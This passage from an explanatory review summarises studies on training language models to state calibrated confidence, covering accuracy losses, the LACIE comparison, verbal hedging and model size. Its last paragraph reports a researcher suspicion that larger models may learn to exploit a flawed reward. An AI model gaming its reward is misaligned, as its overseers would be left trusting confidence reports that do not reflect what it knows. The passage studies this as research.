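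Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, which Li and colleagues fairly call comparable. But it fell in 12 of the 15 cases, and all three models lost at least three points on StrategyQA. Training on a single number seems to have disturbed the answers a little. For Llama, the researchers also added an ordinary text-prediction loss to keep the model close to its original behaviour, apparently because the model sometimes left out the score or repeated itself without it.

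The losses were much larger with LACIE, a 2024 method that Li and colleagues retrained for comparison. LACIE favours replies that are right and sound sure, or wrong and sound unsure. Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 18.5% on HotpotQA and from 74.4% to 53.6% on TriviaQA, though Qwen's barely changed. The accuracy figures don't show whether Llama gave different answers or stopped answering. Either could happen, because LACIE favours wrong replies that sound unsure.

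Training on scores can also improve hedges. Li and colleagues asked their trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in words, and GPT-4o estimated the confidence those words conveyed. The calibration error averaged 14.8 points, compared with 19.1 for the original model under the same instruction. They report no accuracy for these hedged answers, so the answers themselves could also have changed, as they can when a model is prompted to hedge.

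The models in these training studies have between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work about as well on larger models but did not test this. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model learns to exploit a flawed reward depends partly on its size, so a method that leaves a small model's answers unchanged could change a larger model's.
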